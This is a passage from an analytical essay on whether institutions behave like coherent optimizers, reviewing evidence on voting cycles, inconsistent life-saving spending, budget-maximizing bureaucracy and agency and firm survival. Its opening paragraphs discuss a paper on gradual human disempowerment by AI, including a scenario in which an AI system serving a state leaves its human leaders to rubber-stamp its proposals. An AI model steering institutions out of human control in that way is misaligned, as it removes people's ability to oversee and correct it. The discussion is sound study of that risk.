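*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, questions how strong the competition would be. Its author expects a few dozen people to control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems advised them honestly, they would see that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. People would also still own capital after wages disappeared, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The author guesses that, if developers solve alignment, everyone losing control is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

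The effect of selection depends heavily on the size of the competitive advantage. If institutions that keep people in charge grow by 2.9 percent a year and the others grow by 3 percent, the others' share rises from 50 to only 51 percent in 50 years. Governments would then have plenty of time to respond, as the essay also argues. If the difference is 2 percentage points, the share reaches 73 percent over the same period, and governments would have to respond much sooner. Neither the paper nor the essay measures the actual difference in growth rates.

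The essay offers only limited reassurance, because if a few dozen people kept control of states that no longer needed anyone else, those states could still push toward outcomes that harm most of their citizens. Its author accepts that competition might concentrate power like this without anyone setting out to seize it. In a longer attempt to make the best case for the paper, with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, the author found the scenario more convincing than expected, though still unlikely.

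Kulveit replied in the comments that a few dozen people don't really control states and large corporations, and that the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. His example was Britain's tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over how to spend that money and now has almost none, although officials still collect it in his name. Kulveit argued that an AI system serving the state might leave the state's human leaders to approve whatever the system proposed.

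Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The essay's author also asked why leaders wouldn't see what was happening and change the AI system's goals. Charles I knew that Parliament threatened his power and still lost. But he lost to organized opponents with clear goals, and the selection argument is supposed to work without such opponents.

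## How inconsistent real collective bodies are

The three-member committee and the simulated university show what inconsistency could do, but the skeptic's argument holds only if real bodies are inconsistent enough to have no objective. Researchers have looked for majority cycles in elections and legislatures, compared what governments pay to save lives, and given groups and individuals the same problems to solve.

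### Counting majority cycles

If people ranked options at random, cycles would be fairly common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or 5.6 percent, produce a cycle. The figure rises to 8.8 percent with very many voters. It also rises with the number of options. Nearly half of all groups of 25 voters ranking ten options would have no option that beats every other. Riker relied on such calculations when he argued that cycles are almost universal and that we merely fail to notice them.

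In 2014, the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the search for real cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, reports that the review covered 47 studies and 265 collective choices, 9 to 10 percent of which showed a cycle. Van Deemen thought this was too little evidence to settle whether cycles matter in practice.

The percentage is probably too high, because historians are more likely to write about a vote they suspect was cyclic than about one with an ordinary winner. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 decisions are cyclic, and researchers report all 10 but only a tenth of the other 990. The published record would then contain 10 cycles among 109 decisions, or about 9 percent, even though the true rate is 1 percent.

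Large surveys avoid this problem because researchers choose the elections before they know whether any has a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys of about 424,000 voters in 253 national elections in 59 countries. The voters had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when they adjusted the sample for underrepresented groups of voters. They found five cycles among all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

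Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, found a similar rate in 1,022 German surveys that asked people to score politicians. Of 181,579 sets of three politicians, 206 formed a cycle, or about 1 in 881. These sets aren't independent, since the same politicians appear in many surveys, but the rate is far below the 6 to 9 percent that models of random preferences predict.

Real preferences produce few cycles because they aren't random. Barbaro and Kurella found that voters mostly prefer parties close to their own place on a left–right scale, so they seldom rank the middle one of three parties last. This makes a cycle less likely than the margins of a close election suggest. In their sample of 938 Dutch voters from 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GreenLeft. There would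 be a cycle if GreenLeft had beaten D66, or if the first two results were both reversed. Sixteen extra voters could reverse those two results, but only if they all ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 third, as only 50 people in the sample did. When Barbaro and Kurella redrew each election's sample at random 10,000 times, only two parliamentary elections, one in Peru and one in Iceland, produced cycles at all often.

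Ideology can't be the whole explanation, because cycles are just as rare in movie ratings. Song describes Nicholas Mattei's analysis of Netflix ratings, in which about 1 in 2,000 sets of three movies formed a cycle. Song offers a more general explanation based on median scores. A majority preferred the politician with the higher median score in all but 213 of 41,512 pairs. Median scores are numbers and can't form a cycle, so cycles can occur only where the scores are close.

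Cycles in majority preferences do occur. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes Romania's 2009 presidential election, in which Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană with 50.3 percent of the vote in the final round. Polls suggest that a majority preferred a third candidate, Crin Antonescu, to Băsescu, and that another majority preferred Geoană to Antonescu. Despite this cycle, Romania did not keep switching presidents, and Băsescu stayed in office until 2014.

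### Small bodies and open agendas

These surveys are strong evidence against the claim that electorates are usually incoherent. They are much weaker evidence about the bodies in this dispute, because an agency's leadership or a company's board has perhaps a dozen members. Kurrild-Klitgaard notes that few studies have examined committees, boards, cabinets or party leaderships. One exception is Malthe Munkøe's study of how Danish town councils chose their mayors after the 2009 local elections. In 4 of 97 cases, the parties' preferences were probably cyclic, and the bargaining in those towns was unstable.

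Cycles seem to be less common in larger groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked voting, analyzed 10,354 nonpolitical polls and found cycles in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. A small board may therefore have cycles quite often, though at a rate of 17 percent it would still have a consistent majority view on most questions.

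Surveys also can't test the theorems about dividing money, because surveys cover a few fixed parties or politicians, while a legislature can always write a new proposal. So the skeptic could be right about budget details even if wrong about elections.

### The Powell amendment

Riker preferred historical cases to surveys, and one of his best known is the US House of Representatives' 1956 debate on a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed denying the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregated schools. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells Riker's account, in which the House had three blocs.

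| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

Northern Democrats, southern Democrats and Republicans split over a House bill to give schools federal money, and any two of these blocs made a majority. Northern Democrats and Republicans preferred the amended bill to the original, all the Democrats preferred the original to no bill, and southern Democrats and Republicans preferred no bill to the amended one. The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, as Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records, and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. On Riker's account, a majority wanted federal money for schools but didn't get it.

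Northern Democrats could have prevented this by voting against the amendment, even though they agreed with it. Riker explained that their constituents would not have understood such a vote. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, replies that when the issue came up again in 1957, the same legislators voted against the desegregation amendment to save the bill. If they could explain the vote to their constituents in 1957, it is hard to see why they couldn't have done so in 1956. Mackie also points out that Riker's first version of the story offered a natural cycle as one possible explanation, and that his second version dropped it.

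According to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957–1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, the House defeated the amendment to the 1957 bill and then killed the bill anyway. There may therefore never have been a majority for school aid. If so, "no bill" would have beaten both versions in 1956 as well, and there was no cycle.

The House never voted on the original bill against no bill in 1956, so the votes can't show whether it would have passed. However, Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, report that Evans and colleagues later found the party's private counts of how members intended to vote. In those counts, enough southern Democrats favored the original bill, or leaned toward it, for it to pass easily. This supports Riker on the point his critics had doubted most, but it doesn't explain why northern Democrats behaved differently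 a year later.

The case was therefore probably a cycle, but one convincing case doesn't show that cycles are common. In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) thinks Mackie's book is strongest in showing how political scientists repeat poorly supported empirical claims that fit prevailing opinion, and less convincing on why Riker's theory might be wrong.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for similar cases systematically. They define a killer amendment as one that causes a bill with majority support to fail, which requires a cycle if members vote according to their real preferences. They examined all recorded House votes from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that the House had defeated on final passage, including 26 that it had first amended by recorded vote. After comparing the coalitions on each pair of votes and reading about the most promising cases, they were left with five likely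 killer amendments, including Powell's, or about one per decade. They may have missed some, because party leaders who expect a killer amendment can keep the bill from coming to a vote.

The House's voting procedure also made the outcome of this kind of incoherence more predictable. Members first chose between the two versions of the bill and then between the winner and no bill. In a cycle like Riker's, that order always favors the status quo if members vote according to their real preferences. A body that used this rule and had frequent cycles would therefore tend to do nothing.

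### What governments pay to save a life

A body can also be inconsistent without any cycle if it pays very different prices for the same thing. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) used published economic analyses, adjusted to be comparable, to estimate the cost per year of life saved for 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000, but it varied greatly by type of measure.

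| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

Moving $2.8 million from a typical toxin-control measure to a typical medical one would lose one year of life and gain about 147. Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated the total loss from such mismatches across the 185 measures for which they had enough data. Together, these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most effective measures would prevent about 60,200 more.

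The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive environmental measures were proposals that no agency had put into effect. The range of costs in the first study therefore exaggerates how erratically the government spends. A difference in cost also isn't always a mistake, because people may reasonably want to pay more to prevent a risk that a factory imposes on its neighbors than one that a driver accepts.

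Hospitals, insurers, Congress and several agencies each decided on some of the 185 measures, and some laws limit how far agencies may consider costs. Each agency could have been consistent by its own standards. The results are evidence that the US government as a whole lacks a single ranking of ways to save lives, but they don't show that the Environmental Protection Agency lacks an objective.

By Tengs and Graham's figures, actual spending prevented 49 percent of the deaths that the best use of the same money would have prevented, so the inconsistency wasted about half of the possible effect. A set of institutions that pursued something harmful this inefficiently could still do about half the damage of a perfectly organized one.

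### Penalties that make sense only one at a time

Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov (2002), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, found the same pattern in punishments. In one experiment, people acting as jurors set damages in one or both of two cases. In the first, a manufacturer had not made a child's pajamas fire-resistant enough, and the child was burned when they caught fire. In the second, a bank's dishonest dealings cost another bank $10 million. People who saw only one case imposed higher damages for the fraud, but those who saw both raised the child's award above the bank's.

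Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons jurors make. A juror who sees only the pajama case compares it with other injuries, and one who sees only the fraud compares it with other frauds, where the sums are large. Only a juror who sees both cases has to decide whether hurting a child is worse than defrauding a bank.

Official fines show what happens when nobody makes that comparison. At the time, the maximum fine for a serious US workplace safety violation was $7,000, while a violation of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could cost $25,000. Each fine may look reasonable beside the same agency's other fines. The government is then consistent within each field but inconsistent between them, much like Cyert and March's firm, whose departments deal sensibly with their own problems.

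But the participants in the pajama experiment answered as individuals, so their incoherence didn't come from combining different people's preferences. This kind of incoherence therefore isn't unique to institutions, and if it disqualified a body from having objectives, it would disqualify most people too.

### Groups compared with their own members

In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed many experiments comparing groups with individuals. They concluded that groups generally reason better and come closer to the predictions of game theory.

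In a well-known puzzle, participants read about Linda, a woman described as outspoken and concerned about social justice. They say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because everyone it describes is also a bank teller. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the puzzle to individuals and to groups of two or three who could discuss it.

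| | Wrong without payment | Wrong when paid for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 58% | 33% |
| Pairs | 48% | 13% |
| Groups of three | 26% | 10% |

When a question has a correct answer, groups have an advantage because one member who sees a mistake can explain it to the others. Groups do less well on questions of preference, which have no correct answer to point out. Bateman and Munro (2005), in *An Experiment on Risky Choice Amongst Households*, asked 76 couples to choose between gambles, first separately and then together. The couples' joint choices departed from expected utility in much the same ways as the partners' individual choices. Rockenbach and colleagues (2007), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, also found that teams were no closer to expected utility than individuals. The teams' choices still had higher average payoffs and less risk, which suggests that a group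 can get better results without becoming more coherent.

Discussion can even make a group more erratic. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) asked more than 3,000 people to decide on punitive damages individually and then in about 500 mock juries. The juries typically awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and in about a quarter of cases they awarded at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. Discussion made the awards harder to predict but mostly raised them. An observer who couldn't reliably predict any one jury's award could still have predicted correctly that juries would generally be harsher than individual jurors.

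Ant colonies are the clearest case of a group that is more consistent than its members. *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) reports an experiment on *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities and prefer a nest with a dark interior and a narrow entrance. The researchers offered two nests, one darker and the other with a narrower entrance. They then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not the other. A consistent chooser should ignore it. The decoy changed which of the original nests single ants preferred, but had no such effect on whole colonies.

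Colonies probably avoid this mistake because the decoy misleads an ant that compares several nests, and few ants in a colony do. Most scouts visit only one nest, and the better it is, the sooner they bring others to it. The colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one nest. In a later experiment, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) offered single ants and colonies either two nests or eight, half of them poor. Single ants chose poor nests more often with eight nests than with two, while colonies did about equally well with both.

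A group of many choosers isn't necessarily incoherent. Its coherence depends on how it combines their choices and on whether their interests conflict. All the ants benefit from a good nest, whereas the three committee members want different projects. An agency whose staff all gain from its growth may be coherent about growth, like the colony, but incoherent on other subjects, like the committee.

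### Do outsiders exploit inconsistent institutions?

There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone using repeated majority votes to money-pump a real legislature or board. Even the Powell amendment's supporters lost one bill rather than making a series of payments. Real bodies seldom reopen a question immediately, and the members of the 1957 House apparently anticipated the trap.

The closest documented cases involve inconsistent rules rather than votes. In German "cum-ex" trades, banks and investors sold shares they had borrowed or not yet acquired around the day a company paid its dividend, so two parties appeared to own the same shares. The company withheld tax on the dividend once, but both parties received certificates crediting them with the payment. On a dividend of €1,000 taxed at 25 percent, the state collected €250 and could refund €500. Traders repeated this for years. A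 2007 change in the law left a gap for trades through foreign banks, which the government closed only in 2012. Estimates of the loss are around €10 billion.

A US tax credit became another example in 2009. Congress had offered businesses 50 cents per gallon for mixing alternative fuels with fossil fuels. American paper mills had for decades burned black liquor, a by-product of making pulp, without adding anything to it, but they began adding some diesel to qualify. Congress was therefore paying them to burn more fossil fuel under a policy meant to replace it. International Paper alone received about $2 billion before Congress let the mills' credit expire at the end of the year.

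Both schemes resemble money pumps, because the government accepted each transaction under its own rules and lost by its own standards. But they also show that exploitation has limits. Each scheme ended once the losses became conspicuous, although Germany took far too long to stop it. The German state also collected more than €400 billion in taxes every year while the trades went on, so its losses were small by comparison. Nobody has measured how much institutions lose this way overall, or how much of the loss comes from inconsistency and how much from careless drafting or lobbying. On present evidence, one can't assume that exploitation will drain an incoherent institution's resources before the institution does any harm.

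Surveys can show whether a group ranked its options consistently at one moment, cost comparisons can show how much is wasted when it doesn't, and experiments can show whether discussion corrects or enlarges people's errors. To find out whether a body's decisions tend in one direction, researchers have to follow the same agency or firm for years and record its budget, staff and powers while its other policies change.

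## Whether agencies and firms steadily seek budgets, survival and growth

The claim that an incoherent body can still do steady harm assumes that real agencies and firms keep seeking something, such as more money or survival. The economist William Niskanen proposed the best-known theory of this kind for government agencies. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that officials maximize their agency's total budget because their salaries, reputation and power all rise with it. He expanded the theory into a book in 1971.

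### A bureau that maximizes its budget

Suppose a legislature would pay at most aQ − bQ² for Q units of a bureau's output, so that each extra unit is worth a little less to it than the one before. Producing Q units costs at least cQ + dQ², so each extra unit costs a little more. Output is efficient when the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives Q = (a − c)/(2(b + d)).

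A budget-maximizing bureau doesn't stop there. It keeps expanding until the money it can get only just covers its costs:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², which gives Q = (a − c)/(b + d).

This is twice the efficient output. Suppose the bureau inspects bridges, with a = 200, b = 0.5, c = 80 and d = 0.25, and money in thousands of dollars.

| | Efficient output | Budget-maximizing output |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 80 | 160 |
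| Total value to the legislature | 12,800 | 19,200 |
| Total cost | 8,000 | 19,200 |
| Value minus cost | 4,800 | 0 |
| Value of the last inspection | 120 | 40 |
| Cost of the last inspection | 120 | 160 |

An auditor would find nothing wrong with any single inspection, since the bureau does each as cheaply as possible. But the second 80 inspections cost 11,200 and are worth only 6,400, and that loss of 4,800 cancels everything the public gained from the first 80.

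The doubling holds only if costs limit the bureau's output. If c were 40, the bureau would stop at 200 inspections because one more would be worth nothing to the legislature. It would receive 20,000 for work that costs 18,000, and would have no reason to reveal the difference.

Niskanen also assumed that the bureau has no competitor, and that it knows how much the legislature would pay while the legislature doesn't know the bureau's minimum costs. In his model, the bureau offers its whole program for a single budget, so the legislature can't buy 80 inspections instead of 160. Miller and Moe (1983) replied that legislatures choose how to oversee their bureaus and needn't give them this advantage. If a legislature hides how much it would pay and first asks what each level of output would cost, the bureau loses much of its bargaining power.

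Even if every assumption holds, the model predicts growth only up to 160 inspections, where the bureau stays until something changes. If the legislature cut it to 120, it would try to get back to 160, so it satisfies the weak reading of "optimizer", but it has a definite target. It also expands too much when demand rises. If a rises from 200 to 230, the efficient output rises by 20 inspections and the bureau's by 40. Niskanen therefore expected bureaus to put a lot of effort into promoting their services.

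### How the model fared

The budget-maximizing model predicts that when a public service becomes 1 percent cheaper to produce, output will rise by more than 1 percent, because a bureau limited by its costs uses the savings to expand its budget. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) compared this prediction, and another about the demand for public employees, with existing research on government activity and found that the research supported neither.

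*Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991) cites a study by Thomas Borcherding which found that public demand could explain only about half of the growth in the public sector. Officials' ambitions could explain some of the rest, but so could lobbying or the rising cost of services that are hard to automate.

Kiewiet's chapter appeared in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection that André Blais and Stéphane Dion edited to assess Niskanen's theory. Blais and Dion concluded overall that officials tend to ask for larger budgets, but that the evidence is weaker that officials gain much personally or usually get what they ask for. Asking for more every year is still a steady push toward larger budgets, even if others often resist it successfully.

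Niskanen later dropped the assumption that officials maximize the total budget and proposed instead that they maximize the discretionary budget, the amount left after paying the minimum cost of the output. The bridge bureau would then choose 80 inspections, the efficient number, because that is where value exceeds cost by the most. It would collect 12,800, do work that costs 8,000, and spend the other 4,800 on things its officials like, such as extra staff or comfortable offices. The public loses the same 4,800 as before, but the bureau has no reason to grow beyond its efficient size. In a 1996 reassessment, Niskanen called the general framework of his book clearly incomplete.

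### What officials want

*Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries in a random sample of US federal white-collar employees. This counts against the idea that officials seek growth to raise their own pay. Civil service rules protect most federal employees from changes in their agency's budget, so neither growth nor cuts affect them much.

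A survey of officials' spending preferences supports the same conclusion. In 1996, the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed senior US federal executives about 15 government programs. They wanted more spending than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid, according to Government Executive (2002). While 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

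State officials vary more. *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) used surveys of state agency heads from 1964 to 1998 and found attitudes ranging from wanting no growth to wanting as much as possible. A later study, *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, analyzed about 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008 and found a notable number of administrators who wanted no expansion of either their agency's budget or the state's. It also notes that administrators may request more or less than they want.

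These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that officials maximize budgets, but they are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that agencies tend to seek growth. Officials who don't want expansion don't necessarily want cuts. Suppose 40 percent of an agency's division heads ask for 5 percent more each year, and the rest ask for the same amount as before. If the divisions are equally large and the legislature grants every request, the agency's budget rises by 2 percent in the first year, even though most division heads asked for no increase. The budget would stay flat only if other division heads asked for less or the legislature refused the increases.

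### Officials who prefer better work to a bigger office

*Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), by the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, gives a different account of officials' interests. An official who campaigns for a larger budget has to put in the effort personally, while everyone in the bureau shares the gain. Junior staff may benefit from new posts but have little influence. Senior officials, who do have influence, are already near the top of the pay scale and would have more people to manage in a larger bureau.

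A ministry also pays much of its budget out to others. If a pensions ministry pays out 10 percent more in pensions, its budget rises sharply, but its officials get neither higher salaries nor more interesting work. Dunleavy therefore separated a bureau's running costs from the money it pays to contractors, citizens and other public bodies. He expected officials in different kinds of bureau to care about these amounts to different degrees.

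Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather work in small, prestigious offices that advise ministers than run large organizations full of routine tasks, so they try to shape their bureau by moving the routine work elsewhere. Britain seemed to fit this argument. From 1988 the government moved most civil servants into separate executive agencies that delivered services, while small policy departments remained close to ministers, and senior officials resisted little. But Margaret Thatcher's government began the reform, so officials may have accepted it because their ministers wanted it.

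Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, examined both theories using Australian federal budgets from 1982 to 1992 and noted that few researchers had tested this literature empirically. If Dunleavy is right, senior officials still exert steady pressure, but toward the kind of work they prefer. That pressure could keep shrinking a department while steadily worsening the service the public gets from offices its leaders no longer want to run.

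### How long agencies last

An agency that doesn't seek growth might still fight to survive. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman traced 175 agencies that existed in US executive departments in 1923. Over the next fifty years, only 27 of them disappeared, or about 0.3 percent a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended by the close of 1997. (The article gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.) The agencies had existed for about 6,550 years in total, so roughly 4 percent of existing agencies ended in an average year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

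Much of the difference comes from how the two researchers chose their agencies. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, six that last five years and four that last a hundred. After the first century, it will have 30 short-lived agencies and 400 long-lived ones at any given time. A researcher who starts from a list of existing agencies, as Kaufman did, would find that 93 percent are long-lived. One who follows every new agency from its creation, as Lewis did, would find that only 40 percent are.

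Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman acknowledged his sample favored continuity. The sample left out every agency that appeared after 1923 and ended before 1973. It also covered only executive departments, which perform many of the state's core functions, while Lewis included independent agencies and some that Congress had meant to be temporary.

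Lewis also defined an ending broadly. Although he excluded agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger one, he counted those that changed their name, location and functions together, even if some of their staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions. The Bureau of Mines ended more completely that year, when Congress withdrew its funding and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months.

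Boin and colleagues followed the 63 federal organizations that date from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Most had either lasted five years or less (19) or at least fifty (20). Political opponents can't explain most of the closures, because a Democratic president and Congress ended 83 percent of the organizations that disappeared.

Political opposition mattered more in Lewis's data. An agency's risk of ending was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled when one party created the agency while controlling both the presidency and Congress and the other party later controlled both. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk peaked about five years after an agency's creation. They argue that politicians need time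 to learn whether an agency is failing, and hesitate to close it because replacing it is costly.

Survival can be weak evidence of pressure from the agency itself. In Lewis's data, agencies created by Congress through law were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive branch, partly because ending them takes another law. Such an agency can outlast its usefulness without doing anything to defend itself. But Lewis notes that the coalition that created an agency often continues to protect it and seek higher budgets for it. This pressure comes from legislators and the groups the agency serves as well as from its staff, and it can continue even after all the staff have been replaced.

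### How long firms last

On these figures, companies end more often than agencies do. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They dated a company's birth from its first sales report in their database and its death from the year it stopped reporting sales. By this measure, about half of the companies disappear within ten years, although estimates of that time range from seven to twelve years depending on the method.

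| Population | Share ending in an average year |
|---|---|
| US agencies that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 0.3% |
| Agencies from Roosevelt's first term, followed to 2007 | 2.5% |
| US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 4% |
| Publicly traded North American companies, 1950 to 2009 | about 7% |

Which kinds of organizations die most often may depend on the definitions used. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organizations die and expected private firms to have the highest average rates, but found the highest rates in the US federal government.

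Companies also don't last as long as they used to. Those that went public in the 1960s had a 50 percent chance of surviving 20 years, while those that went public in the 1990s had a 20 percent chance, according to research described by Carrier Management (2018).

Few of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted were clear failures. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45 percent, and bankruptcy and liquidation only 8 percent. Many of the rest had left the stock exchange or disappeared for reasons not recorded in the database. A company that sells itself to a rival at a good price may have served its shareholders well, so its death is weak evidence about whether it tried to survive.

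The companies' risk of death stayed roughly the same as they aged. This doesn't fit well with the idea that selection gradually fills the economy with firms that are good at surviving. If some companies were much better at surviving than others, the weak would die first, and the older companies that remained should be safer. Older companies may be safer in some ways but more vulnerable in others, for instance because their products have become outdated. Daepp and colleagues also found signs that more firms may survive to extreme ages than a constant death rate would predict.

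### Managers who expand at shareholders' expense

In an acquisition, one company disappears and the other grows, and the buyer's managers may want that growth more than its owners do. Larger firms pay their executives more. By a common estimate, a firm 10 percent larger than another pays its chief executive about 3 percent more. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that this conflict is greatest in firms that have more cash than good projects to spend it on. Managers could return the money to shareholders, but that would leave them with less to control. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration in the early 1980s even though the returns were poor, and bought companies in unrelated businesses.

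*Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, 2005) measured how buyers' share prices moved when they announced acquisitions. From 1998 to 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in the whole of the 1980s. A few very large deals by highly valued companies caused most of the later losses, so this looks more like an occasional disaster than a steady push for growth. Overconfidence could also explain such deals, since a manager who believes in a bad merger will make the same offer as one who only wants a bigger company.

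Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder to test what managers do when owners have less power over them. Firms protected by these laws closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and paid their workers more. Their productivity and profits fell. If managers mainly wanted to build empires, these firms should have expanded faster. Managers who have less to fear from owners may instead prefer to avoid difficult decisions, which harms shareholders without making the firm larger.

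### Budgets that barely move and then jump

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, examines how budgets change from year to year, which surveys and lifespans don't show. It uses inflation-adjusted changes in dozens of categories of US federal spending since the 1940s. Most yearly changes were very small and a few were enormous. Compared with a bell curve with the same spread, there were more tiny and huge changes and fewer moderate ones. Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues later found the same pattern in several other countries.

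Jones and Baumgartner explain why budgets stay stable for long periods and then shift sharply by pointing to limits on attention and to rules that make policy hard to change. Lawmakers can consider only a few subjects seriously at a time, so they leave most budgets close to last year's level while problems build up. When a crisis draws their attention, they make large changes at once.

This pattern is compatible with drift but doesn't establish it, because it describes only how the changes are spread around their average. Suppose a budget rises by 1 point in 18 of every 20 years, jumps by 30 points in one year and falls by 30 in another. It gains an average of 0.9 points a year, but the scatter is about 9.5 points. By the formula used for the three-member committee, the drift takes (9.5/0.9)², or about 111 years, to equal the scatter. Without the two jumps, the growth would be obvious within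 a few years.

The direction of the jumps also matters more than the small yearly increases. In this example, 18 quiet years add 18 points. Over 20 years, the budget would gain 78 points if both jumps were upward and lose 42 if both were downward. A crisis or an election usually decides the direction, and the agency may have little influence over it. For example, spending on airport security rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001, an increase that officials could not have achieved through patient lobbying.

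### The cuts of 2025

Donald Trump's second administration tested agencies' ability to defend themselves more harshly. Within months of taking office in January 2025, it had dismissed most of the staff of the US Agency for International Development, and on July 1 the State Department took over the remaining programs. Lewis would probably have counted this as a termination. The Department of Education lost nearly half its staff that year, but the president couldn't abolish it without Congress. Congress withdrew funding from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit it had created in 1967, and the corporation's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve the organization.

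According to the Office of Personnel Management, about 317,000 people left the federal civilian workforce in 2025 and about 68,000 were hired, a net loss of roughly a tenth. Federal agencies could hardly have lost so many people in one year if they had the power to protect themselves that Niskanen's critics sometimes say his theory gives them.

Optimization pressure would lead to a recovery after a cut, and one year is too short to see that. In an earlier cut, the executive branch, not counting the postal service, shrank from about 2.2 million civilian employees in 1992 to 1.8 million in 2000, then grew to 2.1 million in 2010. Much of the new hiring was for security, defense and veterans' care after the attacks of 2001 and the wars that followed. Without those events the workforce might have stayed smaller, so the rebound may not be like Flint's tree growing back a branch.

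Over a longer period, the number of federal employees has barely changed. It was a little over 2 million in both the late 1960s and 2024, although the country's population grew by about two-thirds. But federal spending rose by about 4 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, to roughly $7 trillion, even as agencies lost staff. Most of the increase went to Social Security, health programs and interest on the debt, which grow under existing law unless Congress changes it.

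The steadiest growth in US government spending is therefore in payments that no agency has to argue for each year, and most of that money goes to retirees, patients and lenders. Agencies' own requests for more money push spending up less strongly. Legislatures can resist them, and a hostile president can override them. The pressure on shareholders' money is strongest in firms with plenty of cash and few good uses for it, but it often leads to idleness rather than expansion. So an organization can be reliably expensive even when the people who run it don't much want it to grow.

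## How disagreement inside a body can push it in one direction

The three-member committee's budget grew because every member wanted more money, and their circular preferences about projects only made the growth less regular. In other bodies, the disagreement itself pushes the body in one direction. Parties that take turns in office can run up debts that neither would choose if it governed alone. Partners who differ in patience can keep postponing a sacrifice they planned to make, and countries that share a fish stock can deplete it. A single decision maker with consistent preferences would have less reason, and sometimes no reason, to do these things.

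### Borrowing to bind a successor

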